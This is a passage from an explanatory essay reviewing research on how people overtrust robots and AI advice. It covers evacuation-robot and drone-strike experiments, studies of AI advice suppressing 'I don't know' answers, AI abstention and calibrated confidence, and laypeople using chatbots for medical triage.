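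The second experiment replaced the bonus with an imaginary emergency. Participants were told to act as they would in a real emergency, and they "survived" if they got out within 60 seconds. About half abandoned the robot after it failed once, while only one of the 30 people with a good robot did. Participants were also warier from the start. In the first round, 69.8% chose the robot, compared with 84.9% in the bonus experiment. Many said they were unwilling to trust a machine with their lives.

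Georgia Tech Research Institute's summary of the earlier simulations is that people did not trust a robot after it had made mistakes. That fits what participants said, but most people in the bonus maze used the bad robot again. The mock fire was more realistic than the mazes, and it also presented the robot differently. In the maze, a screen asked participants whether they wanted the robot, while in the hallway they opened a door and the robot was already pointing. The question on the screen may have reminded people that they could refuse. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) make the related point in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that an observer may take a decision as a sign of trust when the person saw no other option.

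### A virtual fire at Merced

Virtual reality lets researchers lead people towards flames without hurting them. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a virtual reality system they built as an alternative to staging real crises. In late 2026, researchers at the University of California, Merced published results from a virtual evacuation in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Nearly three in five participants followed a robot into simulated mortal danger even though they had watched it lose its way and admit its mistakes, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026).

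The Korean journalist 홍 (2026) gives a fuller account in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*. About 300 students walked through a digital copy of a real laboratory, accurate down to the red stapler on a desk. In the fire scenario, a device around the neck gave off a smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting scenario, participants heard recorded screams and breaking glass. The robot had earlier taken two wrong turns and acknowledged both. When the emergency began, it told participants to follow it, and 59% walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the fire or gunfire.

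Participants were more likely to follow a humanoid robot (69%) than one that did not look human (49%). Those who liked the robot were also more likely to follow it into danger. But when the robot lost power and stopped guiding them, every participant fled to safety or hid.

That last result shows that participants could find a safe option for themselves and were willing to take it. The Georgia Tech experiment had no such comparison, because everyone there met a robot pointing somewhere. The Merced robot's direction was also more clearly wrong, because it led people towards the danger, whereas at Georgia Tech the smoke was on the familiar route.

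People may still behave differently in a real building. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), which describes an earlier system of this kind, proposes repeating virtual experiments in a physical setting to find out. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), people who worked beside a real robot based their trust on its presence and what they saw it do, while people in the virtual version based theirs on outcomes. The advantage of humanoid robots may not carry over to other situations either. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026) that, outside emergencies, people grow more suspicious of a humanoid that makes errors, especially if it is an expressive conversation partner.

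Robots can also do harm by keeping people where they are. UC Merced reports that in another of the simulations, over half of the participants delayed evacuating because the robot told them to stay.

### Random advice about a drone strike

A person in an unfamiliar building has little knowledge of their own to compare with the robot's. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied people who had some knowledge but weren't sure of it. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. In each of twelve trials, they saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol, decided which symbol it had carried, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered and rated their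 confidence again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot agreed or disagreed at random, agreeing with the participant in half the trials whether or not the participant was right. It had told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the final decision was theirs. Participants did not find out during the task whether any answer was correct.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
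|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 people online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed with them in the second experiment, participants ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Decisions about whether to fire changed at similar rates. After a disagreement, participants went against their first identification in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second. However, they gave up wrong first answers more readily than right ones, and they were less willing to change a target from civilian to enemy than the other way round.

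The robot agreed with right and wrong answers equally often, so its agreement was no evidence that an answer was right. Confidence still rose by about 16 points when it agreed. Participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed started at about 66 points in the first experiment and 67 in the second, and lost about 9 and 8 points. Those who switched were unsure both before and after, going from about 49 points to 48 in the first experiment and from about 50 to 54 in the second. Deferring when unsure is reasonable if the adviser is good, but these participants had no track record to show them that the robot was not.

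Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have concluded from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty, but twelve trials provide only weak evidence of that. If a person is right 72% of the time and a good robot is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. This happens in 0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90 = 0.324 of trials. They would disagree at least six times in twelve trials about 16% of the time, so a participant who counted six disagreements could not rule out a good robot.

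Warning participants that the robot could make mistakes did not prevent overreliance. Every participant received the warning, so the experiments can't show whether it reduced overreliance. The warning also applied equally to all twelve answers, so it didn't help participants decide which ones to reject.

### Why people followed

The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that the robot may have become an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. It had an official-looking label, and someone had evidently put it in the building for a purpose. But the virtual robot in the emergency maze also had emergency signs, and about half of the participants abandoned it after one failure. In the second drone experiment, people reversed 65.1% of their answers with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box and 67.9% with a talking humanoid, so a commanding manner can't account for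 many of the reversals.

Holbrook and colleagues tested whether participants were deferring to authority or believed that the robot was good at the task. People who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often when it disagreed. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. The researchers conclude that participants changed their answers at least partly because they believed the robot was competent. Participants gave these ratings after the task, though, so some may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it. Authority and competence are also hard to separate, since people obey a fire marshal partly because they assume that the marshal knows the building.

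A similar assumption could explain much of the behaviour in the mock fire. Alan Wagner, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, said that people seem to think robots know more about the world than they really do. *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) also suggests that people may assume a robot has knowledge that they lack. The assumption can be reasonable, because a building's owner could connect a guide robot to the smoke detectors, and then it might have good reason to send people away from the nearest exit.

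But hidden knowledge can't explain everything. Wagner, Robinette and Howard describe an earlier experiment in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the same room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video. Being in the room gave the robot no extra knowledge about the books. Physical presence may therefore have its own influence, although the first drone experiment found no difference in how often people reversed their answers with a life-sized robot and with a projected one.

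The Merced researchers argue that extreme stress narrows attention and strengthens the urge to rely on others, which becomes dangerous when people treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. Holbrook and colleagues say their drone task was not particularly stressful, yet most participants still gave in to the robot, so stress can't be necessary for overreliance. Stress also doesn't stop people from finding an exit, since everyone in the virtual emergency reached safety or hid once the robot shut down. Nayyar (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, notes that panic is rare in emergencies and that people tend to follow crowds calmly. The Merced explanation requires only a stronger tendency to go along with a companion, not panic. None of these experiments tested it directly by using the same robot and building with and without an alarm.

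Participants may also have trusted the experimenters more than the robot. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the Georgia Tech researchers themselves suggested that participants may not have felt in real danger, may have followed out of politeness, or may have thought that following was part of the experiment. Participants were also mostly young students, who may be more trusting than other people. Someone who believes that a university won't let its volunteers get hurt expects to lose little by following, and under the acceptance rule a small enough loss justifies acting on almost any advice.

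The maze experiments support this doubt. In the two experiments, 73 people used a robot again after it had failed, and 28 of them gave curiosity as a reason. Few people would follow a robot through a real fire out of curiosity. The Merced participants seem to have taken their emergency seriously, since they all fled or hid when the robot shut down. But a student who runs from virtual flames when alone may still assume that they are supposed to follow the guide.

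### The evidence people already had

Participants in these evacuations had a modest structured expectation to compare with the robot's directions. Even in an unfamiliar building, a person knows that an exit sign marks a way out and that the way in is usually also a way out, so a robot that points elsewhere fails the plausibility check. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that in ordinary evacuations people sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit in favour of the familiar entrance. The people who followed the robot gave up a route that they would normally prefer.

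An exit sign shows where the door is but not whether fire blocks the way to it. So when a robot and a sign indicate different routes, people can explain the conflict by assuming that the robot has information about the fire. That explanation is much weaker when the robot leads them towards visible flames.

The robot's earlier errors were the other piece of evidence, and even one or two should have greatly reduced people's trust in it. Suppose that nine in ten guide robots work properly, and that a working robot takes a wrong turn on 5% of trips and a faulty one on 50%. The odds that a robot works start at 9 to 1. If the errors are independent, each wrong turn divides those odds by ten, so after two the probability that it works is about 8%. These figures are invented, but with similar ones the visible exit also becomes the better choice.

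Eight people who used a bad robot again in the mazes said they had not realised it had performed badly. Robinette and colleagues had also dropped several kinds of failure after pilot tests because participants couldn't recognise them. One robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept colliding with a wall, and participants did not realise anything was wrong. A visitor who doesn't know where the exit is can easily mistake a lost robot for one taking a long route.

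Others noticed the errors but did not expect them to continue. In twelve comments, maze participants predicted that the robot would do better in the next round. The same hope may have been stronger at Georgia Tech, where the robot that had wandered into the wrong room now had bright lights and moving arms, as if it had switched to the job it was built for. An experimenter had said that the robot had broken down, so when it was working again, participants might even have thought that someone had repaired it.

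Timing also mattered at Georgia Tech, where people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) reports a matching result from a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants. After a robot had made a mistake, an apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust it could restore trust, but only if it came when the robot asked people to follow again, not immediately after the mistake. Errors and reassurances both seem to have more effect when people are deciding whether to follow than a few minutes earlier.

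The Georgia Tech researchers concluded that a robot in a dangerous situation must either work perfectly or clearly show when it is malfunctioning. Their results suggest that it should show this while people are deciding whether to follow it. But a robot with a wrong map may have no way to detect the fault. Holbrook and colleagues propose making people think before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. Someone in a smoky hallway has little time to stop and think, but a robot that waited to be asked would at least give them a chance to see the exit sign before it started pointing.

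More explanation from the robot could make matters worse. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated an evacuation in which the robot's directions differed from the movement of the crowd. The robot had already made obvious errors, which 64% of people in pilot studies rated as bad performance. Its explanations still made participants more likely to follow it. A robot can give the same explanation or apology whether its map is right or wrong.

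## Questions people cannot answer: AI advice and saying "I don't know"

A person facing a factual question can say "I don't know", whereas someone in a burning building who rejects a robot's directions still has to choose a route. "I don't know" is often the best answer when there is no way to check a computer's reply. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how often people still say it when an AI offers them an answer. Their five experiments had 3,132 participants in total and used questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

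### Six questions about films

All participants got the same six questions, such as what colour the turtle is in the animated film *Momo* and what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Marcoccia and colleagues asked about small visual details that few people write about online, because a language model trained mostly on online text tends to invent them. Participants could always decline to answer. Two of the researchers sorted the answers by hand, counting "I don't know", blanks and random typing as declining, and a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

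In the first experiment, some participants could send each question to a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the others had no AI. Participants answered "I don't know" to 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. The model failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with three stored replies for each question. The shares were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

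There was no penalty for a wrong answer in these two experiments. Under the acceptance rule, a person with nothing to lose should always guess, so saying "I don't know" less often isn't a mistake in itself. Some people may also have said "I don't know" because they couldn't be bothered to think of an answer, and copying one from the AI takes little effort. The later experiments are more informative because some participants had money at stake.

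### Paying for right answers

The other three experiments each had four groups: with and without AI, and with and without payment. Paid participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In one of these experiments, which had 843 participants, a reminder of the payments appeared with every question. The results were as follows, with the share of wrong answers found by subtraction:

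| Group | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 27.8% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| AI, no payment | 10.5% | 87.8% | 1.7% |
| No AI, payment | 26.9% | 32.4% | 40.7% |
| AI, payment | 16.0% | 76.2% | 7.8% |

Among unpaid participants, the share of wrong answers was 47 percentage points higher with AI than without it. About 30 of those points correspond to fewer "I don't know" answers and 17 to fewer right ones, so some participants must have given a wrong answer where they would otherwise have been right. Across all three experiments, unpaid participants' accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it.

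Accuracy with AI was about what blind copying would produce. Two of the eighteen stored replies contained an accepted answer, "white" for the football shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham* and "green" for the turtle, so someone who copied everything would have been right about 11% of the time.

Payment made people somewhat more careful. They asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 without payment, and gave more right answers. They also declined to answer more often, but still far less than paid participants without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would encourage people to decline, and that having AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign of this weakening in any of the three experiments.

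The paid participants with AI lost an average of 6 cents per question, or about 36 cents over the six questions. Those without AI lost about 3 cents in total. Both groups would have done better by declining every question.

The last experiment displayed the AI's reply automatically. Unpaid participants declined to answer 35% of the questions without AI and 1% with it, and paid participants declined 39% and 7%. These figures are very close to those for advice on request, as expected, since unpaid participants who had the choice asked for advice on 88% of the questions. Giving advice only on request, as the researchers in the drone experiments proposed, would have offered little protection here.

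### More confident and less accurate

In one of the payment experiments, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100:

| Group | Average confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| AI, no payment | 75.9 | 10.0% |
| No AI, payment | 37.7 | 33.4% |
| AI, payment | 73.5 | 17.3% |

Without AI, average confidence was close to the share of right answers, although the confidence question didn't ask for a probability. With AI, the two were more than 55 points apart. The larger number of "I don't know" answers without AI can't explain the difference in confidence. In the unpaid group without AI, 17% of answers were "I don't know", and even if all of those had a confidence rating of zero, the remaining answers would average only about 36.

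A right answer gained as much as a wrong one lost, so paid participants should have answered whenever they thought they were more likely right than wrong. Those with AI had an average confidence of 73.5, so answering was sensible given what they believed, but they were mistaken to believe the AI's answers. Reminding people of the cost of errors can't fully correct this, because it doesn't tell them which answers are wrong.

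AI advice can also lower confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people in which a computer's recommendation disagreed with their judgement. Their confidence fell, and fell further among those who rejected the recommendation. People in the drone experiments also became less sure of their answer when they kept it against the robot's advice.

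The difference may depend on whether people already have an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. University of Milan-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a similar finding that people gave too much weight to their own judgement even when the adviser knew more. They accepted that the adviser was better on average but doubted that it was better in the case at hand. Someone who has no idea what Monica drives has no judgement of their own to overvalue. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some film participants apparently gave up answers they would have got right.

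### What deliberately wrong advice leaves open

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately made the advice wrong. Had it been good, people who followed it instead of saying "I don't know" could have been sensibly using a reliable tool. The experiments therefore measure how readily people stop suspending judgement. They can't show whether AI advice does more good than harm overall.

Participants without AI got about 28% of these questions right, so copying an adviser more accurate than that would produce more right answers. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, copying scores better than the paid participants did without AI once the adviser is right about 47% of the time. Declining every question still scores better than copying until the adviser is right half the time.

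Current models might well pass that mark. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were often right on five of the six. All three got Monica's vehicle, a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo, wrong. One answered that she rides a scooter, another that she has no car and takes the bus, and the third named a different Toyota. None declined to answer. No one has tested whether people would give up "I don't know" just as readily with an adviser that is usually right.

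In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. With these rounded figures, a chatbot would have to promote the better fund more than 60% of the time to do more good than harm, because the gains and losses are equal at 60% (20 × 0.6 = 30 × 0.4).

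A maker's interests are among the few things a novice can easily find out about a chatbot. Some participants learned that the chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice, but according to the University of Bayreuth (2026), this did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence.

Surveys of losses can't show the net value of advice either. PBS News (2026), in *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt*, cites a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. That figure doesn't include what other people gained, or what the same people would have lost without the advice.

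### People who distrust AI and still follow it

In 2026, Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, reported investment experiments with more than 1,250 participants in which AI advice influenced even those who distrusted it. According to the pressetext article *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt*, an aversion to AI did not reduce its influence on people's decisions.

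Musso and Kappes (2023) describe two experiments, with 138 and 578 participants. They asked people what kind of adviser they preferred and had them play an investment game over 32 or 26 rounds, with rewards that depended on their decisions. Participants received advice from either an AI or a human, and the researchers measured how much they took it into account. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso explains that they made this comparison because many people prefer human advisers to AI, but it was unclear whether that preference affects how they use the advice.

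The result is less contradictory than it appears, because someone can prefer a human adviser and still think an AI's advice is better than nothing, like a client who distrusts a bank adviser but has no better option. Following the AI's advice is also not a mistake if the advice is good.

Researchers therefore can't use a questionnaire about trust in place of a record of what people do. A company might find that its customers are sceptical of its chatbot and conclude that they will catch its errors, when they follow its advice as much as anyone else. A warning could also lower trust scores without changing people's decisions.

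Survey questions also measure different levels of trust. Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* reports a Gallup survey in which 3% of American adults had a great deal of confidence in AI for financial guidance, fewer than 30% had at least some, and 18% had sought such guidance from AI tools. All the users could be among those with at least some confidence, but counting only people with a great deal of confidence would miss most of them.

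### When the AI declines to answer

The AI could also say "I don't know" itself, in effect checking its answers for the user and withholding the doubtful ones. If the program in the earlier worked example withheld every result that failed the check, about 90% of the remaining results would be right, up from 80%. A user could then accept all of them without judging any and still do better than before. This works only if the program can recognise its doubtful answers.

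*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how people react to an AI that sometimes gives no answer. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

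For one group, the AI always gave advice. The other group learned that it would give advice only when this was likely to help, and for two of the middle decisions it displayed "No advice available." In the last two decisions, both groups received advice to switch to a good option that they had not chosen. The reaction depended on how people rated their own financial skill:

| Self-rated skill | Switched when the AI always advised | Switched when it had sometimes declined |
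|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two groups reacted significantly differently, but the fall among people who rated their skill lower was not statistically significant by itself. How skilled people thought they were mattered here, but the accuracy of their first choices made no measurable difference.

An AI that sometimes declined to give advice seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest. When their first choice was poor, experts who always received advice and those whose AI sometimes declined accepted advice at similar rates before the first missing answer. Afterwards, the first group accepted it 41.4% of the time and the second 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to reduced mental effort, since experts have to compare each recommendation with their own opinion. But they estimate that the reduced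 effort raised experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, compared with an overall difference of 15.

People who have no expectation of the answer are more like the second type of participant. Those participants followed most of the advice whether or not the AI had sometimes declined to answer, so abstention neither discouraged them much nor made them much more selective. The experiment can't show whether abstention protects people from bad advice, because all the advice was good. The researchers also withheld advice at random, so the remaining answers were no more reliable than before. In practice, a novice would benefit from abstention mainly by receiving fewer wrong answers, an effect the experiment deliberately excluded.

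### Confidence that users can read

Declining to answer is a crude signal, because the user gets either an answer or nothing. An AI could instead attach a probability to each answer. A user who needs to be 80% sure could then accept an answer marked 90% and reject one marked 60%, without knowing anything about the subject.

For this to work, the probabilities have to be *calibrated*, which means about 70% of the answers marked 70% are right, and likewise for other values. They must also differ between right and wrong answers. A program that is right 80% of the time and marks every answer 80% is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't use those probabilities to choose among its answers.

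*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in those answers. The study measured the model's confidence by the probability the model assigned to its answer. Participants read the answer with an explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated the accuracy of the answers and were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. The explanations failed to convey useful information about reliability that was present in the models' probabilities.

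Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate, so a detailed reply does not help a user judge whether the answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues then changed the wording of the explanations to express more doubt when the model was less confident. People estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be correct, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models in these experiments are now old, and the method can convey doubt only if the model's probabilities reflect it. If a model assigns a high probability to a false answer, the method makes that answer sound confident and therefore more misleading.

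The wording also matters. Wolczynski and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", could reduce overreliance when people looked up information. Unlike these expressions, a general disclaimer appears with right and wrong answers alike.

Users also need to know how much to trust an adviser's stated confidence. Joshua Zonca, quoted by the University of Milan-Bicocca, compares an acquaintance who is always completely sure with a cautious one who is often right. It is sensible to consider how competent each is and how reliable their confidence is, but people often don't. Someone using a chatbot for the first time has no record of its answers to show whether "I'm fairly sure" means a 60% or a 95% chance of being right.

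OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules on when their models should express uncertainty. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company's models should do so when the uncertainty would or should affect what the user does. It ranks replies from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when it is relevant, and express neither more nor less confidence than they have.

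These documents describe what the companies want, but training can push models the other way. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* (2026) that common tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that admits ignorance. The unpaid participants in the film experiments also had nothing to lose by guessing.

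OpenAI's ranking also doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to an answer being right. Under the acceptance rule, the answer is worth using if a wrong answer would do as much harm as a right one would do good, but not if it would do four times as much harm. The model often lacks the information to determine which case applies to the user, so a reply that includes the probability is more useful than either a confident answer or a refusal.

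## Symptoms and chatbots: laypeople deciding where to seek care

A person who falls ill at home soon has to decide whether to wait, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Remaining undecided isn't safe, because it means staying at home. Most people can't judge the medical content of a chatbot's reply. But they know where it hurts and how it started, and the chatbot has this information only if they mention it.

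In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how 1,298 people in the United Kingdom decided where to seek care. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and the common cold. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five choices: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

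Participants read one or two scenarios, chose where they would seek care and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

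| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right place to go |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | at most about 48% | about 43% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means that at most 48% of the control group named one. The groups did not differ measurably in choosing where to seek care. Overall, 43.0% of those choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The scoring was strict, and calling an ambulance when a trip to the emergency department would have been enough counted as just as wrong as staying home. Still, people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

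The models' lead over their users was much smaller for choosing where to seek care than for naming the condition. Without a user, GPT-4o was right about where to go in 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%, which was not significantly better than the people using Llama 3. Even a user who had copied in the whole scenario and followed the reply would often have gone to the wrong place.

### Where the right answers were lost

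Some of the loss came before the chatbot had suggested anything. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, compared with 91% to 99% when they were given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

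The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a right answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" and "Saudi Arabia"). One model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some participants recovered from such errors. In a kidney stone scenario, Llama 3 first misread the symptoms, but the participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

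The larger loss came between the conversation and the final answer. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations on average, but at most 34.5% of final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. If participants drew their answers from the chatbot's suggestions, a right suggestion was only about 1.2 times as likely as a wrong one to end up in the answer. In the worked example at the start, right results were about 2.4 times as likely as wrong ones to pass the poor check.

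Two participants seem to have based their choice on the chatbot's manner, and one said the AI had seemed "pretty confident". Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could suggest.

Part of the gap between the models alone and the people using them comes from how they were compared. Doctors wrote the scenarios, so the models working alone received every important fact. The participants could have copied the same text into the chat. Real patients have no such text, so the experiment may understate how much they leave out.

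Standard tests did not reveal these failures. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions for which fewer than 20% of their users answered correctly. When the researchers had another language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their results for each scenario did not predict how real people would do. Passing a medical exam is the kind of appraisal Goldman thought novices could use, but it shows only how well the chatbot handles a complete question.

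### One headache, two answers

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), which needs emergency care. Two participants put this case to GPT-4o, both describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in bright light. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), GPT-4o suggested to one that it might be a migraine or a tension headache, and recommended resting in a dark, quiet room. It correctly sent the other to emergency care.

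Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, since the two messages were very similar. But they note that only the second participant said the headache had come on suddenly. That is a large difference, because a sudden start is one of the main warning signs of a bleed. Even without a sudden start, the advice to rest was unsafe, because meningitis can cause the same three symptoms, is on the doctors' list for this scenario and is also an emergency.

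A plausibility check would not have helped the first participant much. Migraine makes light unpleasant and a tension headache can stiffen the neck, so the reply seems to account for everything. A doctor would have asked how the headache began. The scenario included this missing fact, but the participant had no reason to think it mattered.

### Judging finished answers

The participants in that experiment had to describe the symptoms and judge the replies. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) removed the first task in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, which the journal *NEJM AI* published in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. They took 150 questions that patients had sent to doctors on a health website and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the model's answers, and the researchers classed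 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. Three groups of about 100 laypeople then each read ten questions with answers from a doctor or from the model.

In the first group, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is about what a coin toss would achieve, and they were as confident when wrong as when right. The second group judged the answers without knowing the source:

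| Answer | Called valid | Trustworthy (1–5) | Would follow it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

A layperson who accepts 95% of the good AI answers and 87% of the poor ones barely distinguishes between them, with a difference of only 8 percentage points. If 56% of all the answers are good, about 58% of those the layperson calls valid would be good. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The model's answer was that it might, with no guarantee. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The model's answer sounds careful, and nothing in it would alert a reader who didn't already know this.

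The low-accuracy label was broad, however. It included answers that one physician called accurate and the other three rated "maybe", so some of these answers may have been acceptable. The physicians also knew that an AI had written them. When Shekar and colleagues had other physicians rate answers from AI and doctors without knowing the source, they rated the two about equally accurate, while physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower. Participants may therefore have judged somewhat better than the difference of 0.08 suggests. They were also imagining themselves as patients, and someone who is really ill might read more or less carefully.

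### Newer models and newer trials

All of these models are old. Later ones score higher on many medical tests, but the evidence is mixed on whether they give better advice about where to seek care. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, ten times each. The models had to decide whether each case needed emergency care, other medical care or self-care. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall.

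OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The chatbot recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in 52% of emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, including a wait of 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Researchers supplied the cases in a fixed form, so the result doesn't show what happens when patients describe their own symptoms and answer questions.

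*SymptomAI*, a study of real patients by Google researchers (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one version, the user led the conversation, as in an ordinary chatbot. The other four asked for more information before listing possible diagnoses. Some participants later reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other health professional, and the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led version. The two that used standard questions from medical training included the reported diagnosis 77.5% of the time. The two that chose their own questions did so 72.1% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant.

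Interviewing therefore seems to recover some of what users leave out, but it doesn't help them choose among the suggestions. If each list of five contains at most one right diagnosis, and about three-quarters of the lists contain one, about 15% of the listed conditions are right. The study didn't measure which of these conditions people believed or where they went for care.

In another Google study, physicians watched a chatbot take medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six. The true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. The study had no comparison group, and patients at home have no physician watching.

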